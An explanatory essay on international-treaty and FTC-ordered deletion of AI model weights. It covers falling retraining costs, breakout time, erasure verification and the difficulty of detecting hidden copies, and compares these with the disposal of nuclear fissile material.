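# Irreversible deletion of AI models and the falling cost of retraining them

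## What deleting a model removes, and what "irreversible" means in a treaty

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers store the weights as files, and nobody can run the model without them. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would have states destroy the weights of their most capable models while inspectors check that they do it. The aim is to keep a state that later leaves the agreement from resuming where it left off. But training a model of the same ability gets cheaper every year, so weights that would be expensive to replace today may be cheap to replace in a few years. How soon that happens depends on chip prices, research, and what the state kept when it deleted the files.

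### How training produces weights

Programmers don't write the weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put their number at hundreds of billions to trillions in current models, all of them set by an automated process. (The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans.)

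Training a language model works roughly like this. The weights start out as random numbers. The program takes a stretch of text, predicts the next word or piece of a word, and compares its prediction with the real text. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Further rounds usually follow, on sample answers or on tasks that a computer can mark. All of these rounds count as training under *Article II* of the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

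A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues list about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Scher and colleagues stress that the inner workings of a trained model are largely opaque and that nobody can set its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. A developer who has lost every copy has no blueprint for rebuilding the weights and has to train the model again.

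### Why a treaty would ask for deletion early

States usually insist on a way out of the treaties they sign. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none sets a condition under which the whole treaty lapses. They mainly cover a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has reached its goal. Finke expects the signatories of an AI agreement to want a withdrawal clause even more, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views in other fields.

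Article 70 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the treaty that governs other treaties, sets the default legal position after a state withdraws. Withdrawal frees the state from any duty to perform further but does not change the legal situation that earlier performance created. A promise not to train large models therefore stops binding the state on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not reverse a deletion the state has already carried out, and the state has no default claim to have anyone restore the deleted model, but it may start training a replacement.

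In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) conclude that a disarming state should take the steps that are hardest to reverse as early as it can. They consider a state that gives up its last nuclear weapon and changes its mind a year later, perhaps under new leaders. If the state had waited until after disarmament to start destroying its bomb material and enrichment plants, it would still have most of what it needs to rearm, because a year is hardly enough time to destroy them. If it had destroyed them while it was reducing its arsenal, it would have no quick way to rearm.

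Cliff and colleagues report an argument against making disarmament too hard to reverse, which they trace to the writer Jonathan Schell. On this view, states may refuse to disarm if they can never rearm, and everyone's ability to rearm would itself deter cheating, since no state could gain a lasting lead. The US National Academy of Sciences objected that permitted weapons work gives cover to secret work, and that states poised to rearm might rush to do so in a crisis. Both the argument and the objections apply fairly well to AI. A government that believes it could retrain a deleted model at some cost will find it easier to sign a treaty, but its partners will have less reason to trust its signature.

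### What a state loses and what it keeps

Deletion ends the use of the model at once. It also removes a research tool. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, points out that existing models already speed up the development of their successors. Finally, deletion limits distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher) and get much of its ability for far less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the original. Nobody can query a deleted teacher, but developers can still train on any outputs saved beforehand.

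The state keeps its chips, training data, training code, experiment records, staff knowledge, and other models, unless the treaty deals with them separately.

A developer that keeps its experiment records already knows what worked, so it can skip much of the work that came before the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The ratio is rough, since it covers one company in one year and some of the research surely had nothing to do with the released models. But it suggests that a state that deletes the weights and keeps the records has destroyed only what the cheaper part of the work produced.

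Few people know how to develop a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. The notes to *Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, put the number of people worth trusting with a huge compute budget for this work at under 150. A deletion order can't erase what those people remember, and a government could easily keep a group of that size on its payroll.

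Some of the other models are already public. *AI breakout time* argues for destroying the weights of certain named frontier models, but concedes that this would set everyone back only to the level of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It estimates that these models were only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

### Three senses of "irreversible"

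People who call a step irreversible may be making any of these claims:

- The object is unrecoverable: nobody can get the same thing back.
- The object is irreplaceable: nobody can make an equivalent.
- The object is costly to replace: somebody can make an equivalent, but only at high cost or after a long delay.

Writers on nuclear disarmament have largely given up on making it impossible to rebuild the weapons. The usual reason, given in the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, is that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them. *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, an essay on the website New Paradigms Forum, goes further. It calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction" and adds that building the weapons a second time would be vastly easier than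 the first. Cliff and colleagues therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, based on how costly and difficult disarmament would be to reverse. A state that dismantles its warheads but leaves the factories standing ranks near the bottom of their scale. They are also unimpressed by the disablement work at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, which aimed to delay a restart by about a year.

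Deleting a model can make it unrecoverable if no copy survives. Even the original team, running the same code on the same data, would normally end up with different weights, because training starts from random numbers and involves chance along the way. But the team only needs an equivalent model, meaning a newly trained one that matches the deleted model on agreed tests of capability, though its weights differ. A developer that trained the first model and kept everything except the file can make an equivalent any time after the deletion. So the deleted model was always replaceable, and whether replacing it is costly depends on the date. On the scale of Cliff and colleagues, deletion alone ranks with dismantling warheads but leaving the factories standing.

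The "agreed tests" in that definition may overstate how good a model is. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks without making it as good in real use. A cheaply trained model might then pass the tests before it really matched the deleted one, and the deletion would seem to have stopped having an effect sooner than it did.

### Retraining cost and its halving time

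Retraining cost is the lowest cost, at a given date, of training an equivalent model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate the two trends that push it down. Money buys operations, and it buys more of them as chips improve. Operations buy performance, and they buy more of it as algorithms improve. In their notation, an investment of i dollars gives a performance of

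p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve with time. Retraining cost comes from reading the equation backward: hold p at the level of the deleted model and look for the smallest i that reaches it. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in this sum the access effect, since each year more actors can afford the same performance.

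Constant yearly rates turn this into a formula. Suppose the deleted model would take F operations to match today, at a price of P dollars per operation, so that the retraining cost today is C0 = F·P. Let the compute needed fall by a factor a each year, and the price of compute by a factor h. After t years the job takes F/a^t operations at P/h^t dollars each, and the retraining cost is

C(t) = C0 / (a·h)^t.

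The cost has halved when (a·h)^t equals 2, which gives

halving time = ln 2 / ln(a·h).

If a model costs $100 million to train and a·h = 4, the cost of retraining it halves every ln 2 / ln 4 years, or every six months. Retraining costs $25 million after one year, about $6 million after two, and about $1.6 million after three.

A factor of 4 is plausible. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, as over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 200 in four years, or about 3.8 a year, halving every six months or slightly more. Their separate figures for hardware and software give a similar rate. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years (h ≈ 1.4), and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months (a ≈ 2.5), which multiply to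 about 3.6 a year. Most of the fall came from software progress (a), meaning better algorithms and data. For today's language models, a is much less certain, though Epoch AI's best guess is about 10.

The formula counts only the cost of computing, but Pilz and colleagues note that large training runs also take talented engineers. C0 depends on who is paying, because a newcomer may have to repeat experiments whose results the former owner has on file. The values of a and h can also change. If a treaty stopped research and chip improvement completely, both would equal 1, ln(a·h) would be zero, and the cost would never halve.

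### Why cost is not breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state needs, after deciding to leave an agreement, to regain what it gave up. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) explains that under the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. US officials wanted a year so that other governments would have time to respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by March 2022 the US estimate was as little as one week. State Department officials also judged that returning to the old limits would not restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Software progress could similarly shorten the breakout time under an AI treaty, even if the parties restored every physical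 limit.

The cost of retraining a model does not determine how long it takes. Suppose an equivalent model takes 10^25 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A state with 10,000 such chips finishes in 29 days, and a state with 500 needs about 19 months, but both pay about $14 million. A cap on the number of chips can therefore lengthen breakout time a great deal without changing the rental cost. Cheaper chips lower the cost but do not speed up training for a state that may hold only 500 of them. Better algorithms reduce both cost and time. A high cost does not guarantee a long delay, since a rich government with a large computing cluster already running could spend a billion dollars in a few months.

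A state without a suitable data center has to build one first. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12. The state can collect data and hire staff during construction, so its breakout time is closer to the duration of the slowest task than to the total for all of them. US intelligence reasoned similarly about Iran, assuming it would work on the bomb's other parts while enriching uranium.

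Breakout time also depends on the chosen endpoint. Estimates for Iran covered the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one bomb, but not the time needed to build the bomb, as the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* on breakout calculations points out. For a deleted model, the natural endpoint is an equivalent model. *AI breakout time* uses a later endpoint, AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons, and argues that states should stay at least two to three years away from it. It treats deletion and chip limits as partial substitutes, since a pause that permits a stronger model might be as safe as one that permits a weaker model and twice as many chips. The target is long because the estimates are poor, and *AI breakout time* considers it better to aim for three years and get one than to aim for one year and get four months.

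## Model deletion ordered by the US Federal Trade Commission, and how states could check a deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has already made companies delete AI models, mostly specialized ones such as face recognition systems. When a company has trained a model on personal data it had no right to use, the FTC may order it to delete both the model and the data.

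*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces FTC-ordered model deletion to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The firm had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and trained algorithms on them to target advertisements. The FTC ordered the firm to destroy any work product that came "in whole or in part" from the data, and later orders use much the same wording.

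### The orders

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and trained face recognition on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about this and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, Everalbum had 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete every model developed wholly or partly with Ever users' biometric data. For each deletion, it had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not provide for anyone to observe the deletions, but it let the FTC demand records at ten days' notice, interview staff who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer.

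The order allowed Everalbum to build replacement models. The company needed a user's express consent before training face recognition on that user's biometric data, but the order didn't restrict models trained on other data. A year later the company, by then renamed Paravision, swore in its compliance report that it had submitted the deletion statements on time. It was still selling face recognition, which it said was now trained on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers abroad. It also said this technology ranked among the best in the world in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, a US government benchmark. Paravision didn't report what the new models cost or how they compared with the deleted ones, and it may have started on them before the order, since it had closed the Ever app in September 2020.

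The next case concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC charged the companies with collecting children's data without properly telling parents or getting their consent. The settlement, which a court approved in March 2022, gave them 90 days to destroy any model developed with the data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), a note from the law firm Wiley. As in the previous case, the companies had to swear that they had done so. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the FTC had not identified any such model, or even alleged that one existed. An outsider could not tell from the sworn statement whether the companies had deleted anything of value. They could still keep or collect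 children's data if parents consented, and the settlement did not forbid them to train a new model on it.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system produced thousands of false matches. Its settlement with the FTC, announced in December 2023, required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos and 60 days to find and instruct the third parties. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*, it also had to confirm the deletion in writing. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. Unlike Everalbum and WW, Rite Aid could not switch to a replacement, because the settlement banned it from using face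 recognition for surveillance for five years.

Wilf-Townsend lists similar terms in orders against the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo in 2023, the software company Avast and the data broker X-Mode in 2024, and the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. Ring's order made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible". The FTC (2025) counts a 2023 order on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa among its model deletions, but Wilf-Townsend reads it as a limit on future training that let Amazon keep its existing models. His reading fits the terms better, since the order only barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve models.

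The FTC may be losing interest in ordering deletions. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador called deletions "more extreme measures" but did not rule them out. The same day, in March 2026, the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid without requiring any deletion. OkCupid had given some three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. Clarifai deleted them anyway, about twelve years after receiving them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos, but told a congresswoman's office, not the FTC, that it had deleted the models.

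### The case for deletion, and Wilf-Townsend's objection

Supporters of model deletion point out that a company that deletes only the training data can keep using what the model learned from them, and that the model may still contain some of the data. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 training examples word for word. A model can also infer private facts, such as a person's health or sexual orientation, about people who were never in the training data.

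The other reason to order deletion is deterrence. Companies usually gather data to build something, so a company that may keep a model built on illegally collected data keeps much of the profit. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm built on them. If the model is deleted, the regulator also does not have to estimate that profit, which is difficult when the misconduct is part of a large business.

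Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, accepts most of this. But he objects that the orders follow what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which the whole model must be deleted if any of its training data was unlawful. Nobody has to show that the unlawful data made the model more valuable or more harmful, or that the company knew about it.

Wilf-Townsend illustrates this with Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If including the works had been unlawful, the rule would require OpenAI to destroy GPT-4 over 0.000009% of its training data. Without them, the model would have been almost as good at writing code or translating. Officials often defend model deletion as a form of disgorgement, a legal remedy that takes away only the profit that came from the wrong. Wilf-Townsend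 argues that deleting a whole model can go far beyond that.

Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC's own cases were plausibly fair, because models like Everalbum's probably got much of their value from the illicit data. He is more worried about private lawsuits over large models. *The New York Times*, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. When he wrote, no court had ruled on when deletion is appropriate. He wants judges to weigh how culpable the defendant was, how much hardship deletion would cause each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

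### What cheaper retraining does to the penalty

Wilf-Townsend considers deletion most disproportionate when a model was expensive to create, and he cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train. But a company that has to delete a model loses what a replacement costs at that point, not what it originally spent, plus the business it misses while it has no model. If retraining costs fall by a factor of four a year, as in the previous section's example, a $78 million model costs about $5 million to replace after two years and $1.2 million after three. Enforcement often takes longer than two years. Rite Aid, for example, stopped using its system in 2020 and settled in 2023.

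Cheaper retraining makes deletion a weaker deterrent, but it also weakens the complaint that deletion is too harsh. The exception is a model that depended on data its owner cannot lawfully get again. For example, cheaper chips could not have replaced the Facebook profiles that Cambridge Analytica lost.

Even when a company can cheaply retrain a deleted model, deletion protects the people whose data it misused, because a replacement trained on lawful data does not use their photos. This protection matters a great deal to a privacy regulator. The parties to an AI treaty would hardly care about it, because they want the other side to lack a capability, regardless of whose data produced it. The Rite Aid settlement is the most useful precedent for such a treaty because it combined deletion with a ban on using a replacement.

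### What a proof of erasure shows

The FTC can give some weight to a US company's sworn statement that it has deleted a model, because lying in one is a crime and the agency can demand records and question staff. No court can try a rival government for perjury in the same way, so the other parties to a treaty would want evidence that doesn't depend on that government's word.

States would first need to confirm that the file to be deleted is the model in question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the closely related task of checking that a state's declared models and their outputs were produced as it claims. For a deletion, inspectors could run the same prompts through the declared file and the model the developer has been running for customers, then compare the outputs. The same model can give slightly different outputs from one run to the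 next, and Baker and colleagues outline ways to control for this. They also want such checks to keep the models, data and code confidential, since no state will agree to an inspection that lets its rivals steal the weights.

Inspectors can then use a technique called a proof of secure erasure to establish that a particular device no longer holds the data. Suppose the device stores M bits. The inspectors fill it with M bits of fresh random numbers. They then read all of these back, or have the device compute a short checksum from them with a key that they reveal only at that moment. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a device that still has all of them has no room left for anything else. If it had kept k bits of the old data, it would be missing k bits of the random numbers and would have to guess them, with a chance of success of

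1 / 2^k.

The chance of guessing 100 random bits correctly is less than one in 10^30, and a model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. The test is also quick, since filling a two-terabyte drive at 200 megabytes a second takes under three hours.

The proof depends on the inspectors knowing the device's true capacity and having cut it off from other machines during the test. If they can't be sure of both, they can watch someone shred the drive instead.

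### Copies elsewhere

Neither an erasure proof nor a shredder can show that no copy exists on another device. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so inspectors can't detect a copy by looking for something missing. They also can't test every storage device in a country, let alone abroad. A widely used model will have existed in many places, because every group of machines that serves it to customers needs the weights, and developers keep backups. A government might delete every copy it knows of and still miss one that a contractor kept or a foreign intelligence service stole. The FTC faced a smaller version of this problem with Rite Aid, which had to instruct third parties to delete their material but could not delete it itself.

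The scheme proposed by Baker and colleagues applies only indirectly to deletion. They designed it for rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to check that a state's declared uses of such computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for this. Three monitor the chips, using security features built into them, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

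Chip monitoring cannot reveal a stored copy of a model, because storage uses no AI chips. It could reveal a state that brought the copy back into mass use. It gives only weak assurance against use on a smaller scale, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the chip-based layers of verification until the technology improves substantially.

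People are therefore the main source of evidence about a hidden copy. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to set up, and such programs have precedents. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are. Interviews may reveal inconsistent stories, but only if the people involved can't lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's cooperation, though third parties will find it harder to check the agencies' reports.

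A rough calculation shows how much the number of people matters. If n people know of a copy, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it in a given year, the secret survives t years with probability

(1 − p)^(n·t).

If each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of revealing it in any given year, a secret shared by 20 people has about a 5% chance of lasting three years, and one shared by three people has a 63% chance. A training program needs a large staff, so whistleblowers are a reasonable safeguard against secret training. But keeping a stored file needs very few people, and a government would presumably choose them for loyalty, which would push each person's chance of revealing the secret well below 5%.

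So inspectors could certify with high confidence that a declared file was the model and that the devices they tested no longer hold it. They could report at most that years of interviews, intelligence work and open channels for whistleblowers had produced no sign of another copy. This would not prove that no other copy exists, but it would be some evidence, and the evidence would get stronger the longer those channels stayed open.

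A hidden copy is most valuable soon after the deletion, because retraining gets cheaper over time. A state that kept a copy can run the model on the day it leaves the treaty, while a state that kept none has to train a new one. For the $100 million model in the previous section's example, the copy saves the full $100 million if the state leaves at once, but only about $1.6 million if it leaves after three years. In both cases, it also saves the time needed for training. Even if every copy is gone, falling retraining costs gradually undo the effect of the deletion.

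## Uranium and plutonium: destroying a scarce input

A state that destroys its bomb-grade uranium and later wants it back has to repeat the enrichment, much as a state that deletes a model has to repeat the training. But enriching a kilogram of uranium to bomb grade takes as much separation work today as it did in 1945, and that work has become cheaper only slowly. The United States and Russia have spent decades on agreements to destroy such material, and in one case they disagreed about what counts as destroying it.

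### Why the material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium) to sustain a chain reaction. In Kovac's *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (2026), Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nuclear security nonprofit, calls getting enough of this material the hardest step towards a weapon.

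Designing a bomb seems to be easier. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a secret experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The laboratory told three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the bomb and had no uranium or plutonium.

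Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to about 5% for most power reactors and preferably above 90% for a bomb. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by just over 1%, so a plant has to separate them by mass, a little at a time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment "the main barrier" to making uranium for weapons.

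The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections of nuclear sites around a "significant quantity": 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, with roughly this much material the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Some critics consider these amounts far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut both to about an eighth of their current values.

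The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and leaves T kilograms of waste, called tails. The effort is

SWU = P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x_p, x_t and x_f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the tails and the feed. Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, works through an example with natural uranium as the feed and 0.3% uranium-235 left in the tails. One kilogram of 93% uranium then takes 202 SWU and 232 kg of natural uranium. A significant quantity counts only the uranium-235, so it comes to about 27 kg at this enrichment. Replacing it takes about 5,400 SWU and 6.2 tonnes of natural uranium.

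The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* reports a March 2022 market price of $92 per SWU. At that price, 5,400 SWU would cost about $500,000. Almost any government could afford that, but no commercial supplier would sell it bomb-grade uranium. The government would need its own enrichment plant, and the technology is tightly controlled by other governments. An AI developer without its own data center, by contrast, can rent one.

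### Diluting 500 tonnes of weapons uranium

In 1991 the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested turning uranium from Soviet warheads into fuel for US power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993. Russia mixed the bomb-grade uranium with uranium containing much less uranium-235 until the blend was fit only for reactors, and shipped it to the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, puts the total at 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, the equivalent of about 20,000 weapons (*Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia*, 2013). Deliveries ran from 1995 to December 2013, and at one time the fuel supplied nearly 10% of US electricity.

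US monitors worked at four Russian plants. According to NTI, they reviewed documents and used portable instruments to measure the uranium's enrichment at several stages. Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* reports that Russia monitored US plants in return to confirm that the fuel went only to peaceful uses. These checks covered the uranium that Russia put into the programme and could not show how much more it had. Inspectors checking the deletion of a model would similarly be unable to tell whether hidden copies remained. But nobody can copy uranium, so each kilogram that Russia diluted still reduced its stock by a kilogram.

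Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, can produce 27.1 million SWU a year, according to the World Nuclear Association. The table estimates how much Russia gave up, using Holdren's figures and assuming that the weapons uranium was 93% uranium-235 and that Rosatom's plants did no other work.

| Starting material | Work for one significant quantity | Work for 500 tonnes | Time at Rosatom's full capacity |
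|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | 5,400 SWU | 101 million SWU | 3.7 years |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 1,600 SWU | 29 million SWU | 1.1 years |

Russia could in principle replace in under four years the highly enriched uranium it took 18 years to dilute and deliver. It would need about 116,000 tonnes of natural uranium. Russian plants usually leave only 0.1% uranium-235 in the tails, which would cut the uranium needed by a third but raise the enrichment work by half and stretch the job to more than five years. Russia also got some natural uranium from the United States in exchange, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). On Cliff and colleagues' disarmament scale, the programme left the factories intact.

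The second row shows why dilution alone is a weak form of destruction. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, when the plant has to process a huge mass of uranium-238. Holdren calculates that 71% of the work needed to reach 93% enrichment is already done when uranium reaches 5%, and 97% is done at 60%, the highest level Iran had produced before the strikes of June 2025. If Russia had diluted its weapons uranium to 5% and kept it at home, it could have restored the stock in about a year.

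The conversion of the uranium was itself reversible, although Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2013) described the US monitors' job as verifying its "irreversible conversion". Russia lost the material when it shipped the fuel abroad, and everyone else lost it when American reactors burned it. The used fuel still contained some plutonium, but extracting it would have required a reprocessing plant.

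Keeping a partly trained model is similar to keeping diluted uranium. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and a late copy preserves the results of most of the training compute. If a treaty required states to delete only finished models, a state could keep a late copy and repeat only the last part of the training.

### The dispute over plutonium

Plutonium is harder to get rid of than uranium because blending it with other isotopes of the same element does not make it unusable in weapons. Reactor-grade plutonium contains much more of the isotope plutonium-240 than weapons-grade plutonium does, but both can be used to make a bomb. *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) quotes a 1997 US government assessment that an advanced nuclear state could make weapons of comparable quality from either.

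In 1994 the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a "spent fuel standard", which says that surplus weapons plutonium should end up as hard to recover as the plutonium in used fuel from an ordinary nuclear power station. Intense radiation from the used fuel protects the plutonium in it. One way to meet the standard is to make the weapons plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium, and use it in a reactor. Another is to mix the plutonium with highly radioactive waste.

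In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, this is enough for 17,000 weapons, or 4 kg each if the figure covers both countries' plutonium. Podvig (2016), in *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?*, explains that Russian experts never believed in the spent fuel standard. They thought that reliable disposal had to change the mix of isotopes, and they also regarded plutonium as valuable fuel. Burning it in reactors created the radiation barrier the Americans wanted and also changed the isotopes, so the governments could agree on a method without agreeing on what made it irreversible.

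The arrangement broke down over money. By 2016 the estimated cost of the US programme had passed $30 billion, about $1 million per kilogram of plutonium. The Obama administration decided to stop building its MOX plant and instead mix the plutonium with an inert material, whose composition is secret, and bury it in New Mexico. Podvig reports that this would cost a third or a quarter as much. But dilution would provide no radiation barrier and would leave the plutonium's isotopic composition unchanged. The agreement also allowed a new method only with Russia's written consent.

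President Vladimir Putin objected in April 2016 that the Americans would keep a "breakout potential" because they could dig up the plutonium and purify it, according to IPFM's *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016). A Rosatom spokesman said that "any chemical method is reversible."

Lyman and von Hippel saw little technical merit in this. Russia planned to burn its own share in a type of reactor that would leave weapon-usable plutonium behind, and to separate that plutonium for reuse, but only after it had irradiated all 34 tonnes. As a cheap answer, they suggested that the United States take about seven tonnes of Japanese reactor-grade plutonium stranded in Britain, blend it with the American 34 tonnes to change the isotopic mix, and bury all 41.

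Podvig thinks Putin described the US plan correctly but was wrong in what he implied about American motives. The National Academy had rejected dilution and burial in the 1990s because it would not stop the country that owned the site from recovering the plutonium. But the United States had little reason to recover it. It had about 90 tonnes of separated plutonium and had declared 61.5 tonnes surplus. Russia had about 128 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, so it would still have had 94 after disposing of its share. Podvig reports that Rosatom officials would admit that Russia didn't particularly care what the Americans did with their plutonium. The change of method mattered mainly because the United States seemed ready to change a binding agreement on its own.

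Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. According to IPFM's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016), the agreement does not seem to have had a withdrawal clause, but in October 2025 Putin signed a law that ended Russia's participation. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) adds that the agreement had never formally been in force, because Russia never published the law that ratified it. Putin's 2016 decree also barred any military use of the 34 tonnes. This pledge appears to stand, although a new decree could revoke it.

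The United States has since changed its method again. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the government to stop diluting and burying plutonium, except where it has legal obligations to South Carolina. The Department of Energy (2026) reported in June 2026 that it was negotiating with five companies over turning nearly 20 tonnes of surplus plutonium into reactor fuel or using it for research. Kovac notes that no operating US reactor is built for plutonium fuel, and that some experts doubt that start-ups could store the material securely.

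Plutonium disposal was so slow and expensive that the United States and Russia had years to reconsider it. Erasing a model takes hours and costs almost nothing, so an AI treaty could require it before the parties had time to reconsider. They would still have to agree in advance on what deletion should achieve. If one side wants to eliminate the files and the other wants to eliminate the capability, both may accept deletion, as the United States and Russia both accepted MOX, and then disagree when someone retrains the model.

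### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and gave them all up. Each contained an estimated 50 to 60 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The government stopped the programme in 1989, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990 but did not tell the public about them until 1993. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) reports that by 1994 South Africa had taken apart the rest of the weapons infrastructure under international inspection and placed its enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards.

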